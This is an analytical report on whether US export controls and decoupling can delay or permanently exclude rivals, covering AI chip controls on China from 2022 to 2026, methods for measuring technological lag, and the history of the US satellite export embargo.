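# Can cutting a rival off from a technology keep it behind? Judging delay against permanent exclusion

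## What technological decoupling is and which tools it uses

Technological decoupling is the use of public policy to cut the technological and economic ties between a country and its rival. The word became common in Washington in the late 2010s, and it nearly always refers to the United States and China, whose companies had spent decades relying on each other's parts, engineers and customers. Neither government has cut those ties completely. Jon Bateman (2022), in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, described a partial separation already well under way. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, complained in the study's foreword that people who told him some separation was necessary could not say whether they meant 15 percent of the ties or 85 percent.

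China also uses decoupling measures. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, mapped the measures on both sides and found them piecemeal and lopsided. American measures tend to single out China, while Chinese measures tend to guard against threats from many sources or build up domestic industry, though some are like-for-like responses to American ones.

### Several aims under one word

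Governments decouple for different reasons, and a policy can achieve one aim while failing at another. Tim Hwang and Emily Weinstein distinguished the main reasons in a 2022 issue brief for CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University. Some advocates want to protect domestic industries. Others want their country to depend less on the rival for important supplies, or want to keep the rival's equipment out of sensitive networks, as in the disputes over 5G telephone systems. And some want to stop the rival from acquiring the equipment and know-how it needs to catch up in a technology they consider decisive. Bateman makes finer distinctions, listing nine objectives that include limiting espionage, denying support for repression and gaining general leverage over China, and he warns against treating them as interchangeable.

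Whether decoupling works depends on its aim. A government that strips a rival's equipment out of its telephone networks may make them safer at once, even if the rival's engineers keep working as fast as before. Banning the sale of advanced chips to the rival may well slow it down, but the domestic chip industry may also lose one of its best customers. The rest of this report covers only the aim of slowing the rival, because the other aims don't bear on whether it arrives late or never.

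Hwang and Weinstein asked how far history supports the belief that decoupling can block a rival's access to an emerging technology and slow its progress, and what makes it succeed or fail. From American controls on satellites, they concluded that decoupling can delay a motivated rival but seems unlikely to exclude it permanently. They also found that it works better when suppliers are concentrated in a few places and worse as the technology becomes a commodity.

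### The legal instruments

Newspapers tend to call all of these measures "sanctions" or "blacklists", which obscures how much they differ. Bateman points out that SenseTime, an AI company, and Hytera, which makes radios, were among the Chinese firms that American controls hit hardest in 2022, but the restrictions on the two companies did not overlap. Different agencies applied them under different laws.

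Most of the restrictions on AI hardware work through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technical knowledge. An exporter who wants to send a listed item to certain countries has to apply for permission, and a great deal then depends on the policy under which officials read the application. Under a "presumption of denial" they start from a refusal. Under "case-by-case review" they weigh each sale on its facts. A good example comes from BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release that announced the first broad chip controls. Exporters now needed a licence to supply a factory in China if the factory made any of the following:

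- logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a smaller number marks a newer, denser process)
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash, which is storage memory, with 128 layers or more

For the same machine going to the same city, officials would presume denial if a Chinese company owned the factory, but decide case by case if a multinational owned it.

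The Entity List restricts exports by customer instead of by product. It names companies and other bodies that US officials have reasonable cause to believe act, or may come to act, against American security or foreign policy interests. In May 2019, BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories. Suppliers then needed a licence to send any of them anything covered by US export rules, however ordinary, and applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS included the affiliates because it expected Huawei to buy through them otherwise. The legal ground for the listing was an indictment over dealings with Iran and had nothing to do with a race in chips, so a government's stated reason for a measure can be a poor guide to how it affects a rival's technology. The committee of departments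 that runs the list can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

Neither tool would achieve much if foreign factories could fill the order, so the foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For example, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, the rule can prevent a company outside the United States from selling chips to China if it used US equipment to produce them. This condition is easy to meet because American firms hold a strong position in chip design software and several kinds of chipmaking equipment. In October 2023 BIS applied the rule to two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export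 Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, any foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) would need an American licence to supply them.

A rival can also buy a company instead of its products. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Hwang and Weinstein note that it has blocked Chinese firms from access to certain leading-edge semiconductor designs.

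Export controls also cover what people know. If a US company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export. According to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status such as refugees, nor to fundamental research that is ordinarily published. The June 2026 version of eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the federal rulebook that holds most of the chip controls, exempts deemed exports from the licence requirements for AI chips and much of the equipment that makes them. The rules are stricter for a few technologies, including know-how for gate-all-around transistors, the newest transistor design, where the exemption excludes people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residence is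 in China. The United States therefore mostly restricts where chips are sent, while letting foreign engineers work on them in American laboratories. The October 2022 rules also barred US persons from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at certain factories in China without a licence.

### From chipmaking machines to models

The AI supply chain starts with the machines that make chips. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and to make the densest chips economically, a foundry needs machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Other machines etch the silicon, lay down thin films and inspect the result. Foundries, above all TSMC in Taiwan, use this equipment to make chips designed by companies such as Nvidia. Packaging firms then join the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that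 supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. Cloud companies and AI developers install thousands of the finished chips in data centres, where they supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train an AI model and later to run it for customers. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them in hours, whereas a lithography machine fills a room and needs its maker's engineers to keep running. A step in the chain is a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that they can deny it to others, and ASML's position in EUV is the clearest example.

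American controls are heaviest at the start of this chain. The June 2026 text of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires licences to send China the more advanced chipmaking tools, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and AI chips. It also required licences for the weights of certain models, under a rule that the government had never enforced and has since withdrawn.

### US policy from 2022 to 2026

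The current policy dates fairly exactly from 16 September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit that the United States had to revisit its old premise about export controls (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He described the old approach as a "sliding scale" on which "we need to stay only a couple of generations ahead". For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

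The change is substantial because a sliding scale has a stopping point. Once the leader is two generations ahead, the policy has met its goal, and the leader can release older products for sale as it advances. If the lead must be "as large as possible", any sale that helps the rival at all counts against the goal. Still, Sullivan did not say that China would never make such chips, or how many years of lead he expected to gain. He also concluded from the restrictions that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia that year that export controls could be more than a preventive tool, because they could also impose costs on an adversary and wear down its forces over time. The speech also covered investment. President Biden had issued the first formal presidential guidance to CFIUS the day before, and the administration was working on a way to deal with American investment in sensitive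 technologies abroad.

The first broad chip controls came three weeks later, on 7 October. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, certain chipmaking equipment and sales for supercomputers. The restrictions took effect in three steps within two weeks. In public, Commerce officials justified them mainly on military grounds. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said the goal was to keep sensitive technologies with military uses from China's military, intelligence and security services. That is a narrower aim than the largest possible lead, and a policy could achieve one without the other, because an army may need only a few thousand chips while a country that wants to match the leading AI companies needs many more. But BIS also linked the rules to the broader aim. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export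 Controls* (2022), the bureau said at a public briefing on 13 October that the rules reflected the approach in Sullivan's speech, and it repeated the phrase about the lead.

The United States kept tightening the controls for more than two years. In October 2023 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the technical definition of a controlled chip, and a companion rule covered chipmaking equipment. From 17 November of that year, sellers also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was located. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, dates the next expansion to December 2024. BIS issued two more rules in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing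 Integrated Circuits* (2025) required companies in the chip supply chain to carry out new checks. The other, which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was far more ambitious and was meant to regulate the spread of the most advanced AI models and of large chip clusters worldwide.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Then it loosened the controls on China itself. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for data centres. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), of 13 January, put this into effect for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, if the seller meets certain security requirements. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes only a small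 formal change, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. In practice, the new policy is closer to the sliding scale that Sullivan had given up, since Nvidia was already selling a newer generation of chips, which the policy did not open to China.

The direction changed again later in 2026. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* reported that the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left the position of Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries unclear for about a year. On 31 May BIS issued guidance that the licence requirement of November 2023 had applied to them all along. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) read this as closing the ambiguity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since 2022 as expanding "in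 fits and starts", which seems right. A Chinese developer faced one set of rules in early 2023, another at the end of 2024 and a third in early 2026, so nobody can measure the effect of "the controls" as if they were a single policy.

The newest measure is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers remote access, which means renting restricted chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. The rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent out computing power on a large scale to companies headquartered in China. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) said that it was meant to align the treatment of remote use with existing controls on physical shipments. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The public can comment until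 19 January 2027.

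## Telling delay, lasting gap and exclusion apart

A policy that aims for the largest possible lead, as Sullivan's did, is hard to prove a failure, because whether China ends up one year behind or ten, an official can say that the lead would otherwise have been smaller. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) is clearer about the result it expects. It argues that good export controls "delay and degrade China's ability to train and field frontier AI", meaning the most advanced AI of the day. But a three-month delay would fit that description as well as a ten-year one.

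Supporters of an aim like "keep China behind in AI" can make it testable by specifying five things: the technology, the level of capability, the rival, the date, and what would have happened without the restrictions. The aim might then become, "Without the chip controls, a Chinese company would have trained a model with a certain test score by the end of 2027, and with them no Chinese company will do so before the end of 2029." In 2030 anyone can check whether a Chinese company trained such a model before the end of 2029, but nobody can directly check whether one would have done so by the end of 2027 without the controls. Much of the disagreement about export controls is about what would have happened without them.

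Changing any of the five can reverse the verdict. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), American and allied restrictions had by then severely held back China's production of AI chips but had not seriously slowed improvements in its AI models. The level of production matters too, since a country that can make one good chip in a laboratory can't necessarily make a million. The verdict can also depend on whether the rival is an army, a company or a whole economy.

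### Three different outcomes

Suppose the leading country reaches some level of capability in 2030. Its rival would have got there in 2031 if it could have bought whatever it wanted, but because of the restrictions it arrives in 2033. The delay is the two years that the restrictions added. The lag is the three years between the leader's arrival and the rival's. The policy would have achieved permanent exclusion only if the rival had never reached that level while that level still mattered.

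A delay is how much later a rival reaches a technology than it would have without restrictions. Analysts can only estimate it, because they can't observe what would have happened without them. They can measure a lag, which is the actual gap between two countries, without knowing what caused it.

Economists have measured lags in this way for whole countries. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, compared 185 countries with the United States in their use of ten technologies, including electricity, cars and personal computers. For each technology, they calculated how many years earlier Americans had used it as much as people in the other country did. They did the same for income and found that Chinese income per head in 2000 equalled American income per head in 1894, a lag of 106 years. Measuring lags in years makes it possible to compare trucks with telephones,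 and the method requires a long historical record only for the leader.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, applies the same idea to AI models. It combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts the time since the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal.

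Sometimes we can establish only a minimum for a lag. The American income figures that Comin and colleagues used start in 1820, and China didn't reach the American level of 1820 until 1982. For 1970, therefore, they could say only that China was more than 150 years behind. Claims of exclusion face a similar problem. If a rival would otherwise have had a technology by 2020 and still lacks it in 2030, the delay is at least ten years, but nobody can yet tell whether it is permanent. Anyone who claims permanent exclusion therefore has to say when the capability will stop mattering, perhaps because something better will have replaced it.

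Clear cases of exclusion are rare, and trade restrictions may not fully explain them. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami calls Iraq's search for nuclear technology in the 1980s a "total win" for the countries that opposed it. Iraq had no strong laboratories or partners of its own. But the opposing countries also used intelligence operations and eventually military force, so the case is weak evidence of what export controls can do alone.

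### How one delay can leave a lasting lag

A lasting lag does not prove exclusion, and it can continue after restrictions end. A rival that loses two years to restrictions and then improves at the leader's pace can still reach every level the leader reaches, only later. In the example above, it reaches the leader's 2030 level in 2033, the 2031 level in 2034 and the 2032 level in 2035, and it stays three years behind for as long as the two keep the same pace.

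Such lags can last a very long time. Nelson (1967), in *The Technology Gap*, judged that something like a technological gap between the United States and Europe had existed for more than a hundred years, even though European industry advanced during that time.

Restrictions can also slow the rival's pace instead of delaying it by a fixed amount of time. For example, a rival that would have kept pace with the leader might now need four years to make the progress the leader makes in three, a delay of one year. Progress that takes the leader six years would then take the rival eight, a delay of two. Seizing a single shipment of chips probably delays a rival by a fixed amount of time. Denying it the machines for each new generation of chips is more likely to slow its pace, which makes the delay grow over time.

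### Turning ratios into years

People often describe a gap as a ratio: the leader has, say, 16 times as much computing power as the rival. To convert this into a lag, one has to know how fast the leader is growing. If its computing power doubles every year, it had half as much a year ago, a quarter two years ago and a sixteenth four years ago, so the rival is four years behind. The general formula is:

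lag = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the yearly growth factor is the number by which the leader's total multiplies each year. With a ratio of 16 and a growth factor of 2, the lag is 2.77 / 0.69, or four years. If the leader's computing power quadruples every year, the same ratio gives a lag of 2.77 / 1.39, or two years.

The lag then grows or shrinks depending on how fast the two sides advance. Let *a* be the leader's log growth rate, which is the logarithm of its yearly growth factor, and *b* the rival's. After *t* years the leader stands at A·e^(at) and the rival at B·e^(bt), where A and B are their starting levels. The lag L is the number of years one must go back to find the leader at the rival's present level, so A·e^(a(t − L)) = B·e^(bt). Solving for L gives ln(A/B)/a + (1 − b/a)t. The first term is the lag at the start, so:

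lag(t) = starting lag + (1 − b/a) × t

The fraction b/a is how many years of the leader's progress the rival covers in one calendar year. At 0.75, the rival covers nine months of that progress each year, so it falls another three months behind.

The table below shows three cases. In each, the rival starts two years behind and the leader doubles its capability every year, so the leader starts with four times the rival's capability.

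| Rival's pace (b/a) | Lag after 4 years | Lag after 8 years | Leader's advantage after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 years | 4 years | 16-fold |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 4-fold |
| 1.25 | 1 year | none | none |

Even the slowest of these rivals improves 64-fold in eight years. It passes the leader's starting level after two years and eight months, so a lag can grow every year without excluding the rival from anything the leader has today. The rival is excluded only if it never reaches the level in question, or reaches it after that level has lost its value. At equal pace, the lag and the ratio both stay constant, but the absolute difference grows. If the two sides start at 4 units and 1 unit, they end at 1,024 and 256, so the difference grows from 3 units to 768. The fastest rival draws level after eight years, which is the starting lag divided by (b/a − 1), here 2 / 0.25.

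Ireland is a real example of a country catching up. Comin and colleagues found that its income per head was 56 years behind that of the United States in 1950 and 13 years behind in 2000. In those 50 years, Irish income grew as much as American income did from 1894 to 1987, a span of 93 years. So b/a was 93 / 50, or 1.86, and the gap in 2000 was 56 + (1 − 1.86) × 50 = 13 years.

A rival's lag also differs from the time it still needs to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), calls the lag the backward-looking gap and the time still needed the forward-looking gap. If both sides advance steadily, the forward-looking gap is the lag divided by the ratio of the rival's pace to the leader's, so a rival two years behind and moving at three quarters of the leader's pace needs two years and eight months.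 In July 2026 scaling01 put the backward-looking gap between Chinese and American models at about six months, but projected that Chinese models would take 11 months from April 2026 to match a model that the American company Anthropic had announced that April. The forward-looking figure is less certain because it is a forecast.

All these formulas assume steady growth, and AI progress has not been steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. When the leader speeds up, the same lag in time means a larger difference in capability. A seven-month lag equals about 4 index points when the leader gains 7 points a year, and about 8 when it gains 14.

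### Crossing a threshold or staying ahead

Some capabilities matter mainly at a threshold. Even a crude atomic bomb can destroy a city, so a country gains most of the bomb's deterrent value from its first few working weapons, even if the leader's are much better. A government that wants to deny a rival the bomb should therefore count the years until the rival's first bomb works, treating delay as a partial success and permanent exclusion as a full one. Once the rival has a working weapon, a lag in its bomb design is worth much less.

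Fighter aircraft are different, because a fighter is useful in combat only if it can compete with the other side's. A rival may acquire every technology the leader had ten years ago and still lose. The leader only needs the rival to be far enough behind when they fight, and a lasting lag can achieve that without any exclusion. How many years of lag are enough depends on how fast the technology improves. If aircraft improve by 5 percent a year, a two-year lag makes the rival's aircraft only about a tenth worse. If a technology's performance doubles every year, the same lag leaves the rival with a quarter of the leader's performance.

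The distinction affects how we judge CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that CoCom did not prevent the Soviet Union from getting key technologies, and begins with the highly advanced propeller designs that American intelligence analysts discovered on Soviet submarines in 1987. The discovery shows that the Soviet Union gained access. To judge whether the controls were worthwhile, we would also need to know how much earlier it would have built such propellers without them, and how far Western navies had advanced by the time it had them. Western progress matters because a quieter propeller helps only as far as it defeats the other side's listening equipment.

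AI has both kinds of capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms, which make AI models cheaper to train. The access effect is that developers with less money can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model than before. The biggest spenders therefore reach each new capability first, and they have usually moved on by the time others reach it.

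Their example of falling costs shows how long a shortage of money might delay a developer. Training a model to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, roughly a 200-fold fall in four years, or 3.8-fold a year. If 3.8 is the growth factor in the first formula above, a developer with a sixteenth of the necessary budget would have had to wait about two years. This assumes that the developer could use the same improved chips and algorithms as everyone else, which chip controls aim to prevent.

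A leader's advantage fades where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so even slow later entrants could catch up. But in direct contests, such as automated share trading, a tiny advantage can bring most of the rewards. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a better model may not protect its owner from a worse one. Even a very capable protein-structure prediction model might not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker model. A government that fears such a weapon gains little from a two-year lead unless it uses that time to prepare a defence.

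### Common errors in judging the results

The effect of the controls is the difference between the rival's present lag and the lag it would have had without them, but many people credit the controls with the whole lag. In the example of 2030, the rival is three years behind, but it would have been one year behind anyway. The gap that Nelson described opened up without any American embargo on Western Europe. Subtracting the lag from before the controls can also mislead, because the rival might have been catching up. A rival that was two years behind when the controls began might still be two years behind eight years later. If it would have drawn level without them, as in the last row of the table, the controls caused the whole of the present lag, even though the gap hasn't changed.

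One therefore has to reconstruct what would have happened without the controls, and each step adds uncertainty. AI Frontiers attempts this for SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The Dutch government blocked the sale of SMIC's first EUV machine, which would otherwise have arrived in 2019. The remaining steps are plausible guesses. SMIC would probably then have bought many more machines, the Chinese government would probably have invested more, and SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC.

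The opposite mistake is to blame the controls for everything the rival achieves after they begin. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, warns against judging controls from anecdotes without asking what would have happened without them. It points to solar panels and electric cars, where Chinese companies took the lead without export controls driving them to it. Chinese success in chips would therefore not by itself prove that controls had spurred it.

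Ratios, points and years are also easy to mix up. A 16-fold gap in computing power is not a 16-fold gap in what the models can do, and converting it to years requires the leader's growth rate. Index points don't convert to time at a fixed rate either. In 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. But Epoch AI also reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. One likely reason for the difference is that progress comes in jumps. If a rival has just drawn level and the leader then releases a model that is 8 points better, a day later the rival is 8 points behind but has lagged for only one day.

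Critics often call a policy a failure because the rival eventually got the technology, which is fair only if the aim was permanent exclusion. Hwang and Weinstein's CSET brief expects only delay from decoupling. Goswami accepts that a restriction should be judged by the aim of the countries that impose it, yet he writes that the 2008 nuclear agreement between the United States and India "basically admitted defeat". India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, before the main supplier countries formed a group to control nuclear exports, so the group could not have prevented that test. It could still make it harder for India to master the full nuclear fuel cycle, from making the fuel to reprocessing it after use. India took decades to do so, with costs and delays that, as Goswami notes, outside help could have reduced. The suppliers failed if they wanted to stop India permanently, but if they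 wanted to delay it, their success depends on how many of those decades India would have needed without the restrictions.

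## What happened when the United States restricted satellite technology

Hwang and Weinstein think decoupling can delay a rival but probably not exclude it. They base this view on one case, the long American effort to keep satellite technology from rivals. Their CSET brief examines how well those controls worked and why, then applies the lessons to AI. Satellites are a useful example because the controls are old enough for their outcome to be visible. By 2023 China had more than 500 working satellites, the largest fleet after the American one, according to *PRC Space and Missile Capabilities* (2023), the space analyst Kevin Pollpeter's testimony to a commission that advises Congress. It is harder to estimate how much sooner China would have built this fleet if American companies had been free to sell to it.

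### From licensed launches to an embargo

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, recounts that the United States has mostly treated commercial satellites as weapons since 1976. That put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for arms exports, which are stricter than the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. The first relaxation came in 1984, when President Reagan let American satellite companies launch on European rockets. In 1988, when launches were in demand, he agreed to let China launch American-built satellites too. According to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*, the agreement allowed nine launches through 1994, at prices comparable to those of other launch companies.

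After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports to China, but the president could waive the ban if a launch was in the national interest. Presidents did so repeatedly, and armed guards stayed with each satellite until lift-off. Industry groups complained that no other country controlled communications satellites as munitions. In 1992 the State Department transferred control of some of them to the Commerce Department but kept any with militarily sensitive features, such as resistance to jamming. In 1995 it refused to transfer the rest. The Commerce Department appealed to President Clinton, who ordered the transfer in March 1996.

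The transfer was later undone because of an accident that had already happened. On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, tilted as it left the tower, flew into a village and exploded. More than a hundred villagers died or were injured, according to *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*. Another Long March had failed a year earlier with a satellite from Hughes, also an American company, and the insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would insure more launches. Engineers from Loral, Hughes and several other Western companies therefore reviewed the Chinese investigation, with no US official present. They disagreed with its findings and pointed to two other possible causes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the Defense Department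 later concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the real cause.

The advice mattered because improvements to a satellite launcher can also improve a ballistic missile. Commerce officials thought a 1994 licence covered the engineers' analysis. The congressional inquiry that produced the Cox Report found that the companies had needed State Department licences, and some in Congress blamed the looser satellite rules. In 1998 Congress passed a law returning satellites to ITAR from March 1999. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million to settle the charges, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes, agreed to pay $32 million.

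The next reform helped American exporters everywhere except in China, which has been under embargo since 1999. The Departments of Defense and State's *Final Report to Congress* (2012) identified two types of satellite that did not belong on the munitions list, and in November 2014 control of commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, explained that Congress had set the condition that no American content, however trivial, could go to China, even inside a foreign product. Hoffner suspects that this condition made the reform politically possible. The United States loosened the rules again in October 2024, though SpaceNews reported that high-resolution radar satellites stayed under the arms rules.

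### What China bought, copied and built

China's progress in space was slow long before 1999. It launched its first satellite in 1970. In the foreword to Roll and Du Bois's *Redshift* (2025), Dean Cheng, a specialist on Chinese security policy, writes that for decades China's ambitions in space exceeded its industrial and financial means. Any estimate of the embargo's effect has to account for this earlier slow progress.

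The embargo did little to stop Chinese companies from *using* modern communications satellites, because they could buy them from other countries. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space Review, reports that Chinese operators had placed more than six orders with European and Israeli suppliers since 1999, and none for a satellite subject to US export rules. The French company Alcatel offered a model supposedly free of American parts, which China could launch on its own rockets, and the first one flew in April 2005.

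Building its own communications satellites took China longer. It developed a large satellite platform, the DFH-4, and sold satellites based on it to Nigeria and Venezuela. The Venezuelan satellite reached orbit in October 2008, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. But in 2012 the Hong Kong operator APT launched a new French-built satellite on a Chinese rocket, which suggests that Chinese satellites did not yet suit every customer.

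Navigation satellites were a harder problem, because nobody sells a finished navigation system. China began launching its first system, BeiDou, in 2000. Dinerman's *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay* called it clumsy and far less useful to an army than the American GPS. China also joined Galileo, Europe's planned system, partly to learn how to build a modern one, while it started work on a second BeiDou. The Europeans never gave China full membership, but they sold it parts. A navigation satellite depends on an extremely accurate clock, and SpaceNews reported that the Chinese government had contracted with a Swiss firm, Temex, for 18 to 20 rubidium atomic clocks. Astrospace's *Il sistema di navigazione BeiDou e le sue radici europee* (2020) considers it plausible that Chinese engineers worked out the design from these clocks, and cites a Chinese news report that a state laboratory had since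 built ten of its own.

China's BeiDou became a global system in 2020, about 25 years after GPS reached full service in 1995. Export controls do not explain the whole lag. Europe faced no American embargo, yet Galileo began its initial service only in December 2016, some 21 years after GPS. The comparison is rough, since European governments spent years arguing over money and had less need for a system independent of the Americans. Still, it suggests that most of China's lag came from how hard and expensive such a system is to build.

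China got some of its rockets and components from the former Soviet Union. Pollpeter reports that China and Russia cooperated on more than 100 space projects between 2001 and 2016, and that a later agreement covered rocket engines and electronic parts. Ukraine, which had inherited much of the Soviet space industry, was another important source until Russia invaded in 2022. The clearest sign that the embargo hurt China involves radiation-hardened chips, which are built to withstand the radiation in orbit. They appear repeatedly in American smuggling cases involving China, and Pollpeter thinks a lack of good ones may be one reason Chinese spacecraft have worn out sooner than American ones.

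China has since gone from buying satellite technology to supplying it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) warns that Chinese satellite networks and launch services are making other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Scherer (2026) judges that China now leads in innovation in navigation and Earth-observation satellites. China still lacks fully operational reusable rockets and a large, modern satellite internet network. MERICS (2026) attributes the lack of a network partly to the lack of reusable rockets, because such a network needs cheap and frequent launches. This gap is also poor evidence that the embargo worked, since SpaceX, the American company that pioneered reusable rockets, left Europe's rocket makers behind as well.

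### The fall from 83 to 50 percent

The best-known statistic in this history is the drop in American companies' share of the commercial satellite market. According to the Space Review essay of 2006, their share averaged 83 percent before the rules changed in 1999 and then fell to 50 percent. The essay attributed a significant part of the fall to the rules, but not all of it, and also mentioned the slump in telecommunications and foreign governments' support for their own industries. People often leave out these qualifications when they repeat the statistic. New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap*, for example, makes it the first of its key takeaways.

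Other people counted differently and got very different results. *Satellite Export Control Rules are Damaging Space Industrial Base*, a press release from the aerospace industry lobby group AIA, reported that the share fell from 73 to 27 percent. Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*, counted new contracts. The 2007 Air Force and Commerce study used three measures.

| Measure of the American share | Before | After | Source |
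|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% | The Space Review |
| Commercial satellites | 73% | 27% | AIA |
| New contracts, geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) | Mowry |
| Revenue, including government satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce |
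| The same, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce |

The last two rows are the most informative. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are large and expensive, and manufacturers compete to build each one. In the late 1990s, American companies also built dozens of small satellites for low-orbit telephone networks such as Iridium. Once those networks were complete, the American share would have dropped under any export rules. Excluding those networks, the share fell only 10 points. The famous 83 percent may well include them too, since it is so close to the 84 percent in the table.

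The timing also makes it harder to attribute the American decline to the rule change. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, typically two or three years after the order. The American share of revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 52 percent in 1999–2001, about half of the total decline, but customers had ordered many of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 before the rules changed. Hoffner adds that much of what flew in 1996–98 was ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR still applied, so the "before" figures also partly reflect sales made under arms controls.

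Orders respond faster than revenue, and they are the best evidence that the rules did real damage. Flight International reported that American satellite makers won 13 orders in 2000 and European makers won 16, which gave the Americans a 45 percent share, compared with a ten-year average of 75 percent. But the market was already shrinking, and with only 29 orders that year, the Americans would have regained their usual share if nine more customers had chosen them.

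Hoffner finds that the share then recovered, returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reaching a record 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. He concedes that it might have been even higher under looser rules. But the same rules were in force during the fall and the recovery, so something else must have driven much of both. He points to the collapse of the telecommunications boom in 2001, which bankrupted several of the American industry's customers.

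If the American share would otherwise have stayed level, the rules could explain at most about 10 points of its decline, judging by the geostationary figures. That is less than a third of the widely cited 33. Still, companies in the 2007 study reported that ITAR lost them $2.35 billion in sales abroad between 2003 and 2006, about 17 percent of their foreign sales, though they had an interest in blaming the rules. Officials refused fewer than 1 percent of licence applications. The main problem was the wait for a decision, which drove away customers in friendly countries. Telesat of Canada, for example, gave an order to the European company Astrium because it was tired of the paperwork.

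European companies took advantage of the restrictions. Alcatel began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and its market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. A European redesign of a star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing, replaced American components with French ones.

State Department investigators found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable of the satellites sold as ITAR-free, contained American parts for which several suppliers had failed to get export licences. China had launched satellites of this type on its own rockets, so restricted American components had been reaching China inside them. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the ITAR-free line by 2013.

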